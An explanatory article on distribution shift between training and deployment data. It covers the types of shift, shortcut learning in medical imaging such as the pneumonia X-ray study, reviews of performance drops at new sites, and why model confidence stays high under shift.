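# Distribution shift between training and deployment, and why users fail to notice it

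## What distribution shift is and who could notice it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers use to build and test a machine learning model and the data that the model receives in use. Most such models come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses a large set of past cases, each an input paired with its correct answer, to select a rule that predicts the answer from the input. The input might be a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, and the answer whether the patient fell ill. Developers test the rule on past cases that they held back, and if it does well, an organisation uses it on new ones. The new cases may come from another hospital, another decade or another kind of customer. The model still returns a prediction for each of them in the same format, but the predictions may be much less accurate than the test suggested.

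Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, means that the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between training and use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected six names from the literature, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and recommended "dataset shift" for every such case.

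### Two distributions, two expected losses

The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses $p_0$ for the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ for the distribution of the deployment data. Both are probability distributions over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct answer. Held-out test cases normally come from $p_0$ too. A shift has occurred whenever $p_0 \neq p^*$.

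To compare a model's performance under the two, one needs a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on each error. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Others weigh errors by their consequences: Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. The expected loss of a model $f$ is its average loss over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, so there is one for each distribution:

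$$R_0(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad R_*(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The model's users care about $R_*$, but a held-out test estimates $R_0$, which it does very well. Developers choose $f$ using only the training cases, so testing $f$ on held-out cases is equivalent to testing it on fresh draws from $p_0$. The average loss over $m$ held-out cases therefore has expectation $R_0(f)$. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the chance that an average is far from its expectation) implies that the test understates $R_0(f)$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 test cases and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that probability is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000.

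Nothing in this argument involves $p^*$. The gap between the two losses is

$$R_*(f) - R_0(f) = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,[\,p^*(x,y) - p_0(x,y)\,]\,dx\,dy$$

and a test set from $p_0$ carries no information about the first term in the bracket. A hundred times as many test cases would fix $R_0$ to one more decimal place and leave $R_*$ as uncertain as before. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) treats this as a condition on data collection. A held-out test can validate any model at all, without assumptions about how the model works, provided that the test cases are a sample from the true target distribution, and the test procedure cannot guarantee that they are.

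Part of the confusion arises because a test set has two purposes, which *When not to use machine learning* (2022) separates. It should contain cases that were not in the training data, and it should represent the setting in which people will use the model. A random split of one dataset achieves only the first. The textbook chapter *Considering the Environment* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars with extra images from a game rendering engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to find that texture.

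### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y|x)$ is how likely each answer is, given the input. In the other factorisation, $p(y)$ is how often each answer occurs and $p(x|y)$ is how likely each input is, given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

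In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y|x)$ stays the same. For example, a developer might train a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and its users might then give it cartoons. The inputs look different, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on a set that is half spam and then used on real mail that is only 10 percent spam. Spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before, but their proportions have changed. This happens inside benchmarks too. *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out that in CLINC, a collection of user requests, those outside the system's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture.

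In a concept shift, $p(y|x)$ itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, the names of soft drinks vary across the United States, so a model that has learned what customers in one region call a fizzy drink will be wrong in another. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring shift, gives the medical example of sepsis, whose definition changed from the SIRS criteria, based on signs of inflammation, to the SOFA score, based on organ failure. A patient with unchanged measurements can have sepsis under one definition and not under the other.

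These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, $p(y|x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, so a change in $p(y)$ alone will usually change $p(y|x)$ too. For example, an ambiguous message is less likely to be spam in a mailbox where spam is rare. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore lists $p(y|x)$ as changed under both label shift and concept shift. Label shift still deserves a separate name because it is easier to correct. Someone who knows the new frequency of each answer can adjust the predictions, whereas a change in what the inputs mean requires new labelled cases.

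Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by defining the terms causally. They allowed covariate shift only where the input causes the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They limited "concept shift" to cases in which the relationship between input and answer changes but the distribution of the cause stays fixed, and set aside cases in which both change as currently impossible to solve. Later work is looser. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts any change in $p(y|x)$ as concept shift. That convention seems more useful, since a hospital's mix of patients may also change when it adopts a new definition of sepsis.

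Inputs that never occur in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs, pose a deeper problem. If $p_0$ gives cartoons a probability of zero, then $p_0(y|x)$ has no determinate value for a cartoon, so there is no answer to whether the relation "stayed the same" there. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measures of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. They propose pairing deployment inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing the answers across each pair. "This is only a covariate shift" is therefore often an assumption. Amodei and colleagues call it very strong and untestable, because it concerns answers that nobody has yet observed. They warn that relying on it could lead to silent failures, in which predictions get worse without any error message, warning or drop in stated confidence. A shift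 also can't always be detected from the inputs, since every answer could flip while $p(x)$ stayed the same.

Shifts also differ in speed. A sudden shift starts on a particular date. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives as examples an abrupt change in the economy or in a lender's loan policy. A shift can also be gradual, with no clear starting date, as when a traffic camera's lens wears a little each month and its images get slightly worse. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of models in use over months, years or decades, notes that the inputs, how often each answer occurs, and the relation between inputs and answers can all change over time. A model installed at a new site, by contrast, may face a shift from its first prediction.

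Sometimes using the model causes the shift. *Considering the Environment* describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, applicants learn to wear Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

### An alert model for 10,000 patients

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A hospital runs a model that raises an alert when a patient seems likely to fall seriously ill. Of 10,000 patients, 10% will fall seriously ill. The model's sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it raises an alert for 80% of the patients who will fall ill. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it raises no alert for 90% of those who will not.

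| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fall ill | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Will stay well | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 800 of 1,700, or 47%. More than half of the alerts are false while the model works exactly as designed, so a nurse who meets a false alert has learned almost nothing about whether something has gone wrong. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of patients who will fall ill,

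$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

The plain error rate is a poor guide here. The model is wrong about 1,100 patients, which is an expected loss of 0.11 when every error counts as 1. A rule that never raised an alert would have a lower loss, 0.10.

The model gives each patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, assess the scores themselves. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will fall ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so among patients with a predicted risk of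 20%, about 20 in 100 should fall ill. Analysts often summarise it by regressing outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks, which ideally gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and an intercept away from 0 suggests that the risks are generally too high or too low. Calibration can fail while the AUROC stays the same. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients would not change, but the predictions would no longer match the observed frequencies.

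### What each party can see

All of these measures require outcome labels, the correct answers for the cases in question. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) draws a line between testing and deployment on this ground: the answer is there in the training data and typically missing at the moment when the model predicts it. Whether anybody obtains it afterwards depends on how people divide the work. Arrangements vary, but in a hospital like the one in the example they might look like this:

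| | Inputs | Predictions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All cases from $p_0$; cases from $p^*$ only if the hospital shares them | Those on the test cases | All for $p_0$, few or none for $p^*$ |
| Deploying organisation (the hospital) | All, in its logs | All, in its logs | Many, but later and often in separate records |
| End user (the nurse) | Her own patients, including signs that the model does not receive | Alerts for her own patients, one at a time | Those that appear while the patient is in her care |
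| Reviewer (a clinician who checks selected cases) | The selected cases | The selected cases | A recorded outcome if there is one, otherwise the reviewer's own judgement |

The developer can calculate $R_0$ but not $R_*$. The hospital comes closest to having the data needed to calculate $R_*$, but only if someone there links each prediction to what later happened to the patient.

Even then the outcomes can mislead, because they are rarely a fair sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies settings where labels exist only for a biased subset of cases. Credit is the classic example, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the hospital, patients with an alert probably get more tests, so an illness among the 8,300 patients without an alert is more likely to go unrecorded. Treatment also distorts the record, because a correct alert will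 look false if a nurse responds to it and the patient stays well.

Amodei and colleagues make two demands of a model in these conditions. It should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. Detection can be as simple as a stated confidence that falls when accuracy falls, or a notice that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Models do not do this by default; the speech recognition systems that some of these researchers had trained were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions of noisy speech. Checking the first demand requires outcomes from $p^*$, which in the example only the hospital has, weeks or months later. A model that met the second demand would warn the nurse before she acted on the alert.

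## How a shift makes predictions wrong

Unless someone updates it, a trained model returns the same prediction for the same input on its first day in use and three years later. Its accuracy can change only if the mix of inputs changes or the correct answers for some inputs change.

A shift can make predictions wrong in five main ways. The model may receive inputs of a kind that was rare in training, or rely on a feature that predicted the answer only in the training data. A given answer may become more or less common. The relation between inputs and answers may change. The organisation may also change how it records and delivers the data. Several of these often occur together. For example, when a model is moved to a new hospital, the patients, scanners and record-keeping habits are all different.

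### Inputs that were rare in training

Training selects the rule with the lowest average loss over the training cases. A group that makes up 1% of those cases has only 1% of the weight in that average, so a rule can be badly wrong about the group and still come out best. Let $L(x)$ be the model's expected loss on an input $x$. In a covariate shift $L(x)$ stays the same for every input, and only the weights change:

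$$R_0(f) = \int L(x)\,p_0(x)\,dx \qquad R_*(f) = \int L(x)\,p^*(x)\,dx$$

Suppose that an alert model makes errors on 10% of patients under 85 and 40% of older patients, and that older patients make up 1% of the training data. Its error rate on a held-out test will be 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 40%, or 10.3%. On a geriatric ward where half the patients are in the older group, the error rate will be 25%, even though the model has not changed.

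In a range with no training cases, the prediction depends on the type of model. A linear regression continues its straight line past the edge of the data. A random forest averages the answers of training cases that it has sorted into the same groups as the new one, so it can't predict anything higher than the highest answer in its training data. The two models can agree closely on every test case and then give very different predictions for a new kind of input, and the training data doesn't show which is better.

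In medicine, the unfamiliar input is often a scan from another machine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models developed on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol had an AUROC 0.05 lower on average when researchers tested them on a different manufacturer's scanners or a different protocol.

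Unfamiliar patients can have a larger effect. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that looks for neck fractures in CT scans. On a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity hardly changed, from 85% to 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means five times as many false alarms among patients without a fracture. The study had only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a review of diagnostic models, includes a more extreme case. One model had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing) of about 82%. It scored between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on languages left out of its training.

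### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, such as how developers collected the cases. Training doesn't separate shortcuts from real signs of disease, because both reduce the loss.

The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

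| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns from pixels, was trained on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

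The likely reason is that the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. The researchers trained a second network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. The network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

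In the pooled data, the hospital an image came from is a strong predictor of the diagnosis. AUROC measures how often a model scores a positive image above a negative one when each is picked at random. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from the NIH, so roughly 73% of pairs consist of a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH. A rule that only recognises the hospital will rank all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set and got 0.861. When they tested their network on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

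That a second network could recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network made use of it. To check, the researchers drew new samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5% while varying how it was split:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
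| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the held-out test and at the new site in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the held-out test result improved and the Indiana result got worse. A developer who chose among these five networks by their held-out test results would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

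The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Two networks, each trained on one hospital's X-rays, had no significant drop in AUROC at Indiana, but each had a significant drop at the other's hospital. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

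The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. A network could tell every time which of the two an image came from, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

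Medical practice also creates shortcuts. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, point out that severely ill COVID-19 patients are usually X-rayed lying down, from front to back, while healthier patients are X-rayed standing, from back to front. A model can then grade severity by the direction of the beam. Zech and colleagues mention that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to find the tube. A test at another hospital might not reveal this, because the network could do well wherever collapsed lungs are treated this way. It could then miss patients who arrive in the emergency department without a tube, who are the ones for whom a diagnosis would be useful.

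### Changed prevalence

In the example of 10,000 patients, 10% will fall seriously ill, and 47% of the model's alerts are correct. Suppose that the share who will fall ill drops to 2% while the sensitivity stays at 80% and the specificity at 90%:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fall ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Will stay well | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

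The positive predictive value is now 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. A nurse who used to find a real emergency in about one of two alerts now finds one in seven. Accuracy, however, rises from 89.0% to 89.8%. The model correctly classifies 80% of the patients who will fall ill and 90% of those who won't, so its accuracy is $0.9 - 0.1\pi$, which rises as the illness rate $\pi$ falls. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends on how ill patients' scores compare with well patients' scores, not on how many patients are in each group.

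The risk scores are wrong too. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

$$\frac{p(\text{ill}|x)}{p(\text{well}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{ill})}{p(x|\text{well})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right unchanged, since ill and well patients look the same as before. The second factor falls from 0.10/0.90 to 0.02/0.98, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 9/49, or about 0.18. A score of 50% means odds of 1, which become 9/49 after correction. The model still displays 50% for a patient whose corrected risk is 9/58, or about 16%.

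A hospital that knows the new prevalence can make this correction for every patient. A calibration analysis of the uncorrected scores would still have a slope of 1, but its intercept would be the natural logarithm of 9/49, about −1.69. Alternatively, the hospital can leave the scores alone and move the alert threshold. To get alerts only for patients whose real risk is at least 20%, it should set the threshold at a displayed score of 58%.

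Both repairs assume that only the prevalence has changed, which is often doubtful. Prevalence might fall because the hospital has extended the model from its sickest wards to all admissions, where patients who fall ill may also show milder signs. The X-ray data contain both kinds of change. With the threshold set separately at each hospital to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, 49% of the pooled network's positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana. Prevalence explains nearly all of that gap, since Mount Sinai's specificity would have given only 1.7% at Indiana's prevalence. But specificity was also lower in Indiana, at 23% compared with 45% at Mount Sinai, and no adjustment for prevalence would restore it.

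### A changed relation between inputs and answers

Huang and colleagues give an example of concept shift in which a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths was trained on data from before vaccination. Once most patients were vaccinated, its predictions would be far too high, even for an X-ray identical to one in the training set.

How a change affects the model's calibration and its ranking of patients depends on which patients the change affects. A new treatment that halved every patient's risk would make only the calibration worse. If the treatment worked only against some infections, the model would also rank patients in the wrong order. Using the model can also change the relation between patients' data and their outcomes, when staff treat the patients it flags.

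*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) reports a possible case. The researchers applied an unmodified model to 152 patients treated after the 928 in the development data. The outcome was about as common as before (51% against 55%), and none of the six predictors differed significantly between the groups. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58 and the intercept −1.23, so the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The relation between the predictors and the outcome may have changed, since neither seems to have changed much on its own. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because a model that fits chance patterns in its development data also produces predictions that are too extreme, and 152 patients are too few to show which explanation is right.

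### Changes in how data are recorded or delivered

The patient record a model receives can change while the patient stays the same. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in two different units, and a normal value of 1.0 in one is 88 in the other. If a laboratory switched units without a conversion step, a model would make predictions for healthy patients as if they had kidney failure. Less obvious changes include a software update on a scanner, a new form with a different default answer, and a blood test that staff now order later in the day.

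In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of diagnostic codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied how this change affected models that predict death in hospital. They used the records of more than 40,000 patients of a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, trained a separate model on each year, and tested each one on all twelve years. The years fell into two groups, before and after the new codes, and the change coincided with worse performance, even though the researchers had first merged the codes of both editions into a few dozen broad categories, which should have hidden much of the difference. This is only a correlation, and other things about the hospital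 may have changed in the same years. The data also give each admission's date only to within about a year.

Late and missing data may matter more than changes in the patients. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems after deployment at one large healthcare organisation and found that these data problems were more closely associated with declining performance.

### Shifts that do no harm

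Many shifts don't change performance. By the formula for covariate shift, how often each input occurs doesn't matter if $L(x)$ is about the same for all the inputs concerned. If the new inputs are easier than the old ones, performance improves. One network in the Parkinson's review scored 96.4% on the research collection its training data came from and 98.2% on brain scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. A shift in a feature that the model doesn't use doesn't affect its predictions.

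A concept shift can be harmless too, at least for the decision. If the hospital acts on every risk above 20%, a patient whose risk has risen from 60% to 70% still gets an alert. For these reasons, the size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage it does. Whether it does any damage can also depend on how performance is measured, as when the fall in prevalence raised accuracy but made most alerts useless.

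### How often performance falls

In the largest count for medical images, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected papers published between January 2015 and April 2021 that had tested an algorithm on both its developers' own data and an external dataset. Of 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 of them (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies predicted which algorithms would decline the most.

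The 81% includes decreases of any size, and chance alone would produce some decrease in about half of the algorithms, so the other two figures are more informative. The external datasets were typically small, which adds noise in both directions. Yu and colleagues also warn of publication bias, which probably makes the results look too good, since developers have little reason to publish a model that failed elsewhere. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), another review from the same period, had both internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

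Newer reviews also find a modest average loss and a wide spread. Suleman and colleagues, who searched for papers from January 2022 to June 2025, report a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. This is weak evidence, because only six studies met their criteria and only four of those gave an AUROC for both datasets. The results table also apparently contains an error, since it lists a study of nasopharynx scans as looking for prostate cancer. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) reports an average sensitivity of 92% in 20 studies with only an internal test and 90% in nine studies with an external one. The two groups tested different models, so the comparison is rough. But the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity in a further external study runs from 32% to 99%, and that range is more useful than the average to a hospital about to install a particular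 model.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that models got worse over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, which is the most quoted figure for this kind of shift. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets, which they had deliberately chosen to have no abrupt changes. The models predicted the weather in Basel, waiting times at outpatient clinics, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, the researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments, in which they trained a model on one year of data and measured its error on data from a randomly chosen later time. They divided that error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio above 1 meant the model had got worse.

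The paper does not state how much the error had to grow to count as degradation. Its datasets also have little in common with the data most medical models use. Of the 32 datasets, 26 concern airports or shares, and the four from hospitals concern delays rather than diagnoses. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) therefore cautions that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. The variation among models may be the more useful finding. On the same data, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its coefficients small) stayed accurate throughout.

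The expected error of a fixed model can grow only if the distribution changes, because if $p^*$ equalled $p_0$, then $R_*$ would equal $R_0$. Vela and colleagues conclude that models "age", and that drift in the data can trigger this but not fully explain it, which can't be right if drift means any change in the distribution. Their results do suggest that a drift too gentle to notice in a plot of the data can ruin some models. The most recent evidence from hospitals covers far fewer models, but these were in real use. None of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed kept the performance it had shown in validation.

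## Why the model gives no sign that it is failing

Most classifiers return a probability with each answer. Under a harmful shift, that probability often stays high, partly because of how models calculate it.

### How scores become probabilities

A classifier first gives each possible answer a score. With two answers, a logistic model needs only one score $s$, the log-odds, which it converts with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $K$ answers, a neural network usually applies the softmax function to its scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$:

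$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's stated confidence.

A logistic model with one input, a weight of 2 and no intercept has the score $s = 2x$. An input of 1 gives a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. An input of 3 gives a score of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. If every training case had an input between −1 and 1, no data support the second prediction, yet it is the more confident one. The score depends on how far the input is from the boundary between the two answers, and the formula does not account for how many training cases were nearby.

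Ordinary recording problems can produce such inputs. If creatinine used to add 0.5 to a patient's score, it would add 44 after a switch to a unit that makes its values 88 times as high. The model would then output a probability of almost exactly 100% for nearly any values of the other inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks behaves in the same way. These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region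 for good, and the gap between the scores of answers $k$ and $r$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r)$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the weights and constants for that region. As long as no two answers have identical weights there, the gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every direction $x$, and the confidence approaches 100%. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions can't catch these inputs, because their confidence is as high as it can be.

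The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. High confidence far from the training data is also avoidable in principle. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training points, give all answers roughly equal probabilities when the input is far from all of those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class scores higher than the original ones far from the data.

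These designs can't help with a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis. The inputs stay the same, so the stated probabilities do too.

### The 2019 benchmark

Most shifts are milder than a change of units. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested how confidence responds as a shift gradually increases. The researchers believed this was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of its kind.

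They used several measures, including expected calibration error, which most later work also reports. To calculate it, one sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of predictions $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

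If a model states 90% for each of 100 predictions and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

The data included handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10), larger photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet), newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and 37 million records of online advertisements (Criteo). The researchers created shifts by rotating or moving the digits and by distorting the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also replaced a growing share of the categorical values in the advertising records with random ones.

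They compared a plain network with several methods meant to give better probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one number $T$, chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data. Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that started training from different random weights. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the shifted versions of three datasets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

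| Dataset | Statistic | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

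Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift increased, whatever the method. Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not usually carry over to shifted data.

Temperature scaling fails on shifted data because $T$ is right only for the data that developers used to choose it. Suppose a two-answer model gives a group of cases a score of 3.5, which means a confidence of 97%, but is right about only 90% of them. Dividing the score by $T = 1.6$ corrects this. If a shift then reduces accuracy on such cases to 60%, $T$ should be about 8.6, but the model still uses 1.6 and outputs 90%. Finding the new $T$ requires outcome labels from the deployment distribution, which are missing.

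In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a Google blog post about the study, Snoek and Nado (2020) wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The study's figures support a weaker claim. Temperature scaling did worse than the plain network on Criteo, but on the shifted photographs it did clearly better than the plain network, though much worse than the ensemble.

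Ensembles work because training data determine a network's predictions only on inputs similar to those data. Networks with different starting weights make similar predictions on familiar inputs but may make different ones on unfamiliar inputs. If one network assigns 99% probability to one answer and another assigns 99% to a different answer, their average is about 50% for each. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shifts, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from size alone.

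Ensembles have limits. On Criteo, the ensemble's calibration error was no lower than the plain network's. In the DNA test, which mixed 10 kinds of bacteria from the training data with 60 others, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more. Networks that have all learned the same shortcut would also tend to agree, so an ensemble trained on the pooled pneumonia X-rays could be confidently wrong at a third hospital.

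### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the 2019 study used artificial distortions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as mammograms from another scanner and tissue slides from laboratories with different staining methods. Ensembles were again better calibrated on shifted data, whichever correction the researchers combined them with. Classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were substantially better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. The best results came from ensembles of these adapted classifiers, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

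For single models, calibration under shift improved when the researchers added unrelated pictures of textures to the data for choosing $T$, about one for every ten ordinary images. This helped even with medical scans. With these pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed specifically for shifts. In ensembles, however, the pictures often made calibration worse, probably because ensembling and adding the pictures both lower the stated confidence, and together they lower it too far. Throughout the study, methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data, and a hospital has to choose a method before it knows which kind of data it will get.

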